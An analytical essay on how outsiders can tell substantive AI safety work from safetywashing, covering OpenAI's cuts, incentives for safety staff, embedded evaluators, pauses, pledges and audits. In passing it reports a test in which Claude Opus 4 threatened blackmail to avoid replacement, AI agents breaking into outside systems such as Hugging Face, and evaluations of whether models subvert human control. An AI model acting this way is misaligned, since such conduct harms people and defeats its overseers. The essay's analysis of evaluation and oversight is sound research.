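In 2026 OpenAI began to cut what its executives called "side quests", a term for optional tasks in a video game. The phrase seems to have come from Fidji Simo, then head of the company's applications business. Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that she warned staff at a company-wide meeting against being distracted by side quests. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) also attributes the words to her and dates them to March. Sam Altman was certainly involved, since he and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were choosing which work to cut. Later reports often credit the instruction to Altman, and by August both TNW and Engadget were doing so.

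The cuts reporters have identified were to products and partnerships. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that OpenAI cut Sora, its video generator, and shifted its attention to profitable work such as coding tools for businesses. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that the company also cut a partnership with Disney.

None of these reports shows that OpenAI applied the instruction to its safety staff. TNW acknowledges that the company never said whether safety counted as a side quest. TNW and Engadget mention the instruction in articles about the supposed end of the Preparedness team, which may suggest a link, but OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

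There is better evidence that OpenAI's focus on ChatGPT affected its researchers. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* spoke to ten current and former employees for an article that The Irish Times republished as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers had to ask top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or got too few to test their ideas. Teams working on image and video generators felt neglected. Chen rejected this description and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power.

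Two of the departures in the article are more relevant to safety. Andrea Vallone led research on how models should behave and was responsible for protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Two people familiar with Vallone's exit called that mission "impossible". The article does not explain whether the obstacle was a conflict with the product's popularity, a lack of resources or the difficulty of the problem, and Vallone did not comment. Tom Cunningham left the economic research team after suggesting that the company was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted it. If accurate, this would be a good example of company strategy displacing a team's goals, but it is one person's judgement, and the team studied economics rather than safety.

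### The case for serving the strategy

A safety team that ignores company strategy can easily end up with no influence. Before Quiñonero's team, Facebook had one like this, a task force on political polarisation that its chief product officer created in 2017. The task force found that reducing polarisation would also reduce engagement, and it described some of its own ideas as "antigrowth". Most of them went no further, and the group disbanded having changed very little, though its members may have kept their original purpose.

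Safety teams that serve their company's strategy are more likely to get what they need. In a statement about its funding for outside researchers, OpenAI argued that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. It also argued that safety research should be tightly integrated with the rest of development.

A safety team also needs other teams to use its work. Fairness Flow could measure bias in thousands of models, but an engineer who was paid to increase engagement had little reason to use it. A tool that also helped the engineer launch on time would probably spread without an order from management. Executives also have more reason to trust a warning from someone who has helped them release products than from someone who has objected to every release.

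A company can also make safety its strategy. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused some of its training in August 2026. Altman told Heath that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, in a passage that thezvi quotes.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability all as requirements, and that everything except capability was becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". If that is right, better safety work lets the company train its next model sooner. Supporting launches and reducing risk would then overlap a great deal, so rewarding one would no longer take much effort away from the other. OpenAI also assigned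 a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, which is far more help than most safety teams could expect if they opposed the company's plans.

Altman has since committed OpenAI to accepting some delay. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, the company now writes a safety case, an argument that the work is safe enough, before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman wrote that slower progress would be well worth it. A team that writes these safety cases serves both the company's strategy and its own safety goals.

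Anthropic's success suggests that customers do not mind a company that talks a lot about danger. In August its annualised revenue was above $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to *TIME* figures that eWeek cites. eWeek attributes the lead to Anthropic's popular coding tool, so the figures show only that a company can strongly emphasise safety and still grow fast.

The timing of OpenAI's change is a reason for caution. Safety became much more important to its strategy after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a failure that embarrassed the company and delayed its work. When the Stratechery interviewer asked why OpenAI had not used its models to check its own sandbox earlier, Brockman answered that the company had built a more secure sandbox early in the year and that older models would have found fewer weaknesses. He conceded that a couple of months earlier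 "could have also been the time".

Safety work that serves company strategy is still useful, because many safety problems also hurt the business. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox, for example, is both a danger to the public and a poor product. But serving the strategy gives a team little reason to work on rare disasters that would mostly harm people outside the company.

### When displacement is likely

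Safety goals are most likely to be displaced when launch work and safety work compete for the same people's time, and only the launch work gives quick, visible results. Both were true in the 100-day example. The risk is smaller when the two kinds of work overlap, as Brockman says they increasingly do at OpenAI, or when the safety team has a good measure of its work. Anthropic, for example, compared its automated search for jailbreaks with outsiders' efforts and got a clear result, so a team could pursue that goal without drifting far from its purpose.

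Strong rewards make safety staff more likely to put company strategy ahead of safety goals, especially if the person who hands out the rewards is also responsible for the launch. A small bonus decided by someone else would make it easier for staff to follow their conscience.

A team with a vague purpose is more likely to drift from its safety goals. Facebook's team was meant to "examine the effects of algorithms on society", which could justify almost any project, so nobody could point to the moment when it had abandoned its job. Testers whose duties are set out in a safety framework are better protected from this than researchers on long-term problems. High staff turnover makes a vague purpose riskier, because new employees learn what the team is for mostly by watching which work gets praised.

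These conditions are a matter of degree, and a team can meet most of them without losing its purpose. Safety researchers can find good jobs elsewhere and often have strong convictions, so if a company pushed them too hard towards launch work, they might leave before their goals changed.

### Changing how companies appraise safety staff

Companies can reduce a safety team's incentive to favour launch work in several ways. The table shows four of them applied to the team with 100 days, equal weights and a measure that detects 25% of risk reduction.

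| Remedy | Change to the example | Days on launch support and risk reduction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered rewards | The company halves the reward for a good score, and the staff have the conscience described above | 50 and 50, instead of 72 and 28 | It relies on staff who care about the work |
| Separate scorecards | Different people do each task, with half of the days each | 50 and 50 | The two groups learn less from each other |
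| Protected time | The company reserves 40 days for risk reduction | 60 and 40 | Managers can borrow the days, and nobody checks the quality of the work |
| Appraisal by the board | Directors put a weight of only 0.3 on launch support, but detect just 10% of risk reduction | 95 and 5 | Directors may know too little to judge |

The economists' result most directly supports low-powered rewards. When the company halves the reward, the staff's own concern about danger stays the same and so counts for more. Low-powered rewards would mean a good fixed salary and a small bonus, with promotions that do not depend much on recent launches. But the company would find it harder to motivate a lazy team or reward an excellent one, and any shares the staff own would still reward them for a successful launch.

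Separate scorecards for launches and safety work only if different people hold them, because a tester scored on both still has to choose how to divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, then give stronger rewards to the person whose work is easier to measure. An AI company could have safeguards engineers support launches while another group looks for dangers that nobody has thought of, but it would lose some of the benefits of integration.

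Protected time lets the same people do both jobs by limiting the competing task. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider such limits a good substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. A company could reserve two days a week on which no launch manager may assign work to its testers. Managers would be most likely to push against the rule in the weeks before a launch, when they could argue that an emergency required everyone. Someone outside the launch team would have to approve any exception and make sure the testers got the days back later.

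The row on the board shows that better motives are not enough, because the directors care more about safety than the managers do but see less of it. The team ends up with slightly fewer days for risk reduction than the 6 it started with. Directors would need help from people who can judge technical work, such as internal auditors or outside reviewers. If that help let them detect half of the risk reduction, the team would spend 42 days on launch support and 58 on reducing risk, with the same weight of 0.3.

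A board could also check a chief executive's changes to a safety team's purpose, which appraisal by managers can't do. At Facebook, the change came from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, so a better scorecard for Quiñonero's staff would not have stopped it. If the board had written down the team's purpose and required its own consent to any change, Zuckerberg would have had to explain to the directors why bias should come before misinformation. They might well have agreed, particularly since he controlled a majority of the votes.

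## Which signs separate substance from reputation

Directors can ask to see how a safety team spends its time, but customers, journalists and most officials have to judge it from outside, using announcements, leaks and resignations. They want to know whether the team's work is substantive, meaning that it changes what the company builds or releases, or what anyone knows about the danger. A test can be substantive even if it finds nothing wrong, but one that any model would pass is cosmetic, however long it took to run.

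### Decoupling and safetywashing

In a 1977 essay, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organisations have similar departments and rules because these bring legitimacy, even when they seem to have little effect on daily work. A hospital with all the expected committees looks well run, so funders and patients trust it, whether or not the committees make anyone healthier. But following every expected rule would often get in the way of the work, so organisations maintain a lasting gap between their formal policies and what they do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

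Suppose an AI company's safety framework requires a review before every launch. The launch team books the review for the afternoon before the announcement, the reviewers sign the form, and no review has ever changed a product. Nobody has lied, and each person may believe that someone else did the real checking.

Meyer and Rowan also noticed that decoupled organisations avoid close inspection, because an inspector would find the gap between policy and practice. A company's attitude to inspection may therefore be a better sign of substance than its policies are.

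Safetywashing means presenting work as safety progress when it does little to reduce danger. It can happen without decoupling, since a company could follow all its own rules and still advertise a better profanity filter as a step towards preventing catastrophes. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index complained of "safety-washing" by companies that market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

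Real safety work can also be good publicity. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, researchers put the model in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When they prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer let it keep running.

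The test was substantive because it taught other developers something about how models can behave under pressure. It also brought Anthropic a huge amount of press coverage, and made the company look candid and its model formidable. But Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* reports that some people on social media argued the results would make users distrust both the model and Anthropic.

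Outsiders can't see whether Anthropic published the result for safety or for attention, and a useful finding is still useful if it also helps with marketing. But outsiders can ask whether a company that cared only about attention would have published it too.

### How to test a sign

An indicator is an observable fact that changes a reasonable outsider's estimate of whether safety work is substantive. A fact is useful as an indicator only if a company interested merely in appearances would show it less often than one doing substantive work.

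The arithmetic is short. If "odds" means the chance that a team's work is substantive divided by the chance that it is cosmetic, then

new odds = old odds × (share of substantive teams showing the sign ÷ share of cosmetic teams showing it)

The table applies this to two imaginary signs, one common and one rare. Substantive teams show the common sign 90% of the time and cosmetic teams 80%. For the rare sign, the figures are 60% and 10%.

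| Estimate that the work is substantive | Common sign (90% and 80%) | Rare sign (60% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting at 50%, after seeing the sign | 53% | 86% |
| Starting at 50%, after finding it missing | 33% | 31% |
| Starting at 20%, after seeing the sign | 22% | 60% |

When nearly all good safety teams and many weak ones share a sign, its presence hardly changes the estimate of a team's quality, but its absence matters much more. A published safety framework is probably such a sign, because serious developers tend to have one and so do companies that want to look serious. Lacking one is a worse sign in some countries than in others. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no framework, but the three Chinese companies among them work under a regulatory system that relies less on voluntary documents.

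Several signs together can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Two independent, rare signs of the kind in the table would raise a 50% chance to 97%. If the same communications department could produce both signs in a week, together they should count for little more than one.

A good sign is harder for an insincere company to produce than for a sincere one. The economist Michael Spence made a similar point about education in 1973. A degree can help employers pick out able applicants even if the course taught them nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get. A degree that everyone found equally hard to get would not help employers tell applicants apart, however much work it took.

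High spending is therefore not enough to show that a company's safety work has substance. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate frontier models. A rich company that wanted only good publicity could spend that much too. Letting an outsider read internal records and publish the findings costs far less. It does no harm to a company unless its records are out of order, in which case it could be disastrous.

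The ranking below follows from this test. It is a judgement, because nobody has counted how often sincere and insincere companies show each sign.

| Sign, from strongest to weakest | Why an insincere company would avoid it | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see internal evidence and publish without the company's approval | They could expose a gap between policy and practice | Give them a narrow question, little time and hand-picked staff to talk to |
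| The company delays or restricts a valuable model | It loses sales | Describe an ordinary delay, or a shortage of processors, as caution |
| The company publishes damaging findings that it could have kept secret | They worry customers and help people who want to sue | Publish frightening stories that make the model look powerful, and leave out dull failures |
| A pause pledge stays in force when it becomes expensive | It may have to stop while its rivals carry on | Attach conditions that are almost impossible to meet |
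| Staff who object keep their jobs and influence | They may object again | Publish a good policy and remove critics on other grounds |
| Experienced safety staff stay | It has to give them work they believe in | Pay them enough to stay, or to leave quietly |
| Written policies, headcounts, computing pledges | It has almost no reason to avoid them | Relabel existing work, or choose vague wording |

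### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outsiders have mostly tested frontier models under conditions set by the developers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, which limited the testers' independence.

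Outside evaluators gained better access in 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, to assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions other than what the report notes. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction matters.

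Outside review can also change what a company publishes. After criticising Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR expected the company to revise the public version of its Risk Report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers could see both the criticism and its outcome.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training and talk to the people who build it. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On September 12 Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too.

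In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

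Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, using details from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

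| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and their results |
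| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's position at Anthropic is the best example so far of the strongest sign in the ranking. A company whose practice differed greatly from its policies would take a serious risk by giving six experts this much access without a veto over what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

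OpenAI's programme is more limited than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may well deter employees from reporting something awkward. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

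METR had proposed a broad survey but will do a narrower job, looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand and fix their models. As thezvi observes, none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, said assessors had been negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more.

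OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and imposing cooling-off periods. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it, but if OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that. Keeping these limits secret would be worse than having them, because readers would mistake a narrow check for a thorough one.

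The terms are also better than those of a summer pilot in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed how OpenAI monitors its agents. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

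An insincere company might well promise employee-like access and then deliver much less, but so might a sincere one whose chief executive made the promise before its lawyers and security staff had seen it. The gap counts against OpenAI, but the next round of assessments will be better evidence because the company will have had time to solve the practical problems.

Access is also of little use to evaluators who lack the time to use it. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' output was often wrong, hard to understand or missing key details.

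Who should pay evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. It also pays Accenture to evaluate it, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reason to want the models to turn out safe.

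### Delayed and restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its most capable model, from general sale, although its own policy did not require it to. Its willingness to give up those sales suggests the decision was more than a gesture.

Commercial motives could also explain a restricted release. Calling a model too dangerous to sell can make it seem more capable, and the announcement included evidence that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A developer short of processors might also prefer to serve a few large customers and describe the shortage as caution. Restricting the release also makes it harder for competitors to study the model and reduces the risk of a lawsuit if somebody uses it in an attack.

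No public evidence shows how much weight Anthropic gave to any of these motives. Whatever the motive, the restriction kept the model out of most hackers' hands. But these motives make it more likely that an insincere company would have done the same, so the restriction is weaker evidence of how Anthropic will behave when caution brings no commercial benefit.

A government can also give companies a business reason to be cautious. Within days of Fable 5's release in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. After that, developers whose models were good at hacking had a selfish reason to show they were being careful.

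OpenAI's slowdown in August came after these orders and its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the attack and early evidence about Astra as the two developments that showed the growing risks. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own framework also required stronger safeguards before work on Astra could resume. The company therefore followed a written rule even though the pauses in training were expensive.

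But an insincere company would also have had strong reasons to slow down. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second attack by its own agents could have harmed the company more than losing a few weeks of work. More than 1,000 technology employees had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. Altman also presented the pause as brief from the start. He wanted Astra to be generally available after a delay that was "hopefully not too long", according to Fiegerman (2026), in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

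Security professionals disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. Most of those quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* welcomed the pause. But John Strand, who owns a security firm, noted that the same companies had warned everyone else more than a year earlier that safeguards were needed, but had not put them in place themselves. TNW proposed a good test, which is whether OpenAI announces the next pause itself or somebody else discovers that one was needed.

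A delay can be much weaker evidence of a company's sincerity when it follows a public embarrassment. Suppose that 70% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would delay a model after an embarrassment. Seeing a delay would then raise an even chance that a company is sincere to only 64%. If 50% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would delay without an embarrassment, seeing a delay would raise that chance to 91%. OpenAI's slowdown is closer to the first case and the Mythos restriction to the second, although the publicity Anthropic gained from its restriction makes it weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

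A company could make its claims about safety delays more convincing by giving an outside evaluator the planned launch date in advance. The evaluator could later confirm that the company postponed the launch because of a safety finding, without revealing the original date to competitors.

### Bad news from the company itself

A company that publishes bad news about its own model risks losing customers, and its rivals can avoid that risk by staying quiet. In April 2025, shortly before the headlines about blackmail, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and one governance expert called the report "meager". Fewer companies will disclose problems if the public punishes only those that do.

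The best evidence comes from companies disclosing findings that nobody else could have revealed. OpenAI could not easily have hidden the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim had its own records. Later in July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. By then journalists were looking for similar cases, so admitting to one was less damaging than it would have been in June. Meta followed in August with an intrusion by one of its own models. The public learned something about the danger from all three disclosures, but they are only moderately good evidence of how much else these companies would volunteer.

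Outsiders also can't tell how complete a set of disclosures is. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that allegation yet. If it is right, someone who had read only about the most famous incident would have badly underestimated the problem.

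A selective company would probably publish dramatic findings from artificial scenarios, which make a model seem clever, and leave out the fact that a monitoring system had been switched off for a month. Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers is therefore more convincing than the blackmail story. The disclosure was dull, made the company look careless and did nothing to advertise the model.

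### Pause pledges

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections for increasingly dangerous models. The company made an easily checked promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would decide what the next danger looked like before building a more dangerous model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the latest policy still lacked the promised definition of ASL-4. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. It later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The 2023 policy, however, had also promised detailed tests that would give early warning. Anthropic's main version history did not mention the dropped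 promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

Pledges to stop work have weakened too. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes Anthropic's policy of October 2024, under which the company would delay releasing a model that came close to certain dangerous abilities until it could contain the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, version 3 of the policy replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. They also found weaker commitments at OpenAI and Meta, and concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its own. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

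The companies have a serious argument for this. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful rivals will take the lead, and the public may be no safer. A company may also learn that an early pledge was badly designed, and rewriting it is more honest than leaving it published with no intention of following it.

The opposing argument is that a pledge has to bind when breaking it is tempting. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about staying in the race. If each company may lower its standards when a rival does, one careless developer could lead all the others to lower theirs.

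In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support one. It would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at once under terms that each could verify. The companies left open what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Until somebody settles those questions, supporting the pause requires very little of a company, so readers can learn little about any one company from its support.

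Weakening a pledge doesn't by itself show that a company is insincere. An insincere company could keep an impressive promise for years without intending to obey it, and so avoid the criticism that comes with an honest revision. The timing of the change is more informative. A company that explains a change a year before the rule would apply has probably reconsidered the rule itself, but one that makes the change in the month when the rule would have stopped a launch probably did so to let the launch go ahead.

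### Protection for critics, and resignations

Companies can write an excellent whistleblowing policy in a week, so outsiders learn more from how companies treat people who complain. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details. The best policies offered several ways to report, including anonymous ones, and covered breaches of the company's safety framework. They were weakest on what happens after a report, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero for checking that the system works.

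The reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records that did not match their policies. Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a former employee from criticising the company. Google DeepMind had faced complaints of retaliation. The reviewers finished their work before OpenAI's disputed firing of the three safety researchers.

These records are imperfect evidence, because outsiders hear mostly about disputes that go badly. If a tester objects to a launch, wins the argument and gets promoted, no newspaper reports it. Companies also find it hard to answer accusations about individuals without breaching those people's privacy. A retaliation complaint may be unfounded, and an absence of complaints may mean that employees are too frightened to complain.

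Resignations usually get more attention than they deserve. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter to colleagues. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI, and that people at Anthropic and elsewhere faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter deserves to be taken seriously as the view of someone who had seen the work closely, but outsiders could not check it because Sharma didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule or releasing a particular model too early.

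A prominent departure is weak evidence that a safety team is cosmetic, because people also leave for better offers, illness or exhaustion. Business Insider, cited by TNW, counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, and most of them did not work on safety. If 60% of cosmetic safety teams and 40% of substantive ones lost a prominent member in a given year, one such departure would lower the probability that a team is substantive only from 50% to 40%.

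A resignation is stronger evidence when the person makes a specific claim that others confirm. For example, about half a dozen people backed up Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI. A resignation also carries more weight when the person gives up something valuable, such as unsold shares, to speak. Quiet teams are hard to judge because staff who would lose a lot of money by criticising their employer may stay silent whatever they think.

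### What the scorecards measure

Most people don't have time to follow all these signs, so they may prefer a grade. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, journalism, benchmark results and the institute's survey of the companies.

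Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, using fixed standards rather than ranking them against each other. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
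|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The broad groups are more reliable than the exact order. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute gives it a C+ in one part of its text and a C in another. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 points apart. A different choice of reviewers could easily have changed OpenAI's grade or swapped Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it probably wouldn't have moved Mistral above Anthropic.

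The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. This makes the index vulnerable to decoupling, since a company that described an excellent review process and ignored it could get a good grade until somebody exposed it. Some indicators go beyond documents and cover serious incidents, how companies treat critics, and whether outsiders tested a model before release. The benchmark results also measure real behaviour, though many partly reflect how capable a model is.

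The reviewers also graded OpenAI on its risk assessment weeks before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and before the slowdown in August. These events would have been the best test of the evidence, and they could reasonably change the grade in opposite directions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a narrower scorecard, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

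Stelling and colleagues tested whether the scores were low only because the standard was unrealistic, given that aviation has had decades to develop its rules. They imagined a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. It would have scored 54%, so most companies could have tripled their scores by adopting measures that a rival had already promised. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the imaginary company would have scored 75% against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal audit no role.

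This study measures only what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues say that a documented commitment may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A careful company with a badly written framework would score poorly. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the scores are more useful as a baseline for measuring change than as a guide to 2026.

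Scores for companies' written safety frameworks are still useful, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. If a framework sets a measurable threshold, employees, journalists and courts can compare the company's actions with it.

### Making false claims expensive

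Financial audits work partly because they discourage companies from making claims that an auditor would contradict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits of AI developers. Auditors would examine confidential evidence about a developer's models, computer security and decisions, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

The indicator test shows why this could help. Almost any company can claim that it tests its models thoroughly before staff use them. If 90% of substantive teams and 80% of cosmetic ones make the claim, it raises the chance that a team is substantive from 50% to only 53%. Suppose that audits deterred most cosmetic teams, so that only 30% still made the claim. The same claim would then raise the chance to 75%.

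Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the lowest to be the best that current practice achieves. At the next level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Today's evaluators can therefore detect carelessness more easily than deliberate deception.

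Audits can also become a formality. Developers who choose and pay their auditors can look for a lenient one. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a separate body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. An audit's conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change, because a model can change within days.

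Regulators can also impose penalties. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

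A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that either company deceived anyone. But the FTC's authority covers deceptive practices, so its investigators can compare what a company told its customers with its own records. Suppose a developer advertises that it monitors all its agents, while an internal report shows that it monitors half of them. An investigation could expose a difference that would otherwise come out only through a leak, and the executives who approved the advertisement may have to explain it under oath.

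The threat of an investigation probably matters more than the fines in California's law on safety frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earned in about 13 minutes at its August rate of revenue. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

A company can avoid penalties for false claims by promising less. Its lawyers may replace "will pause" with "may consider pausing", and an auditor who checks only whether the company kept its word would find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors check developers against regulations and industry best practices as well as the developers' own policies.
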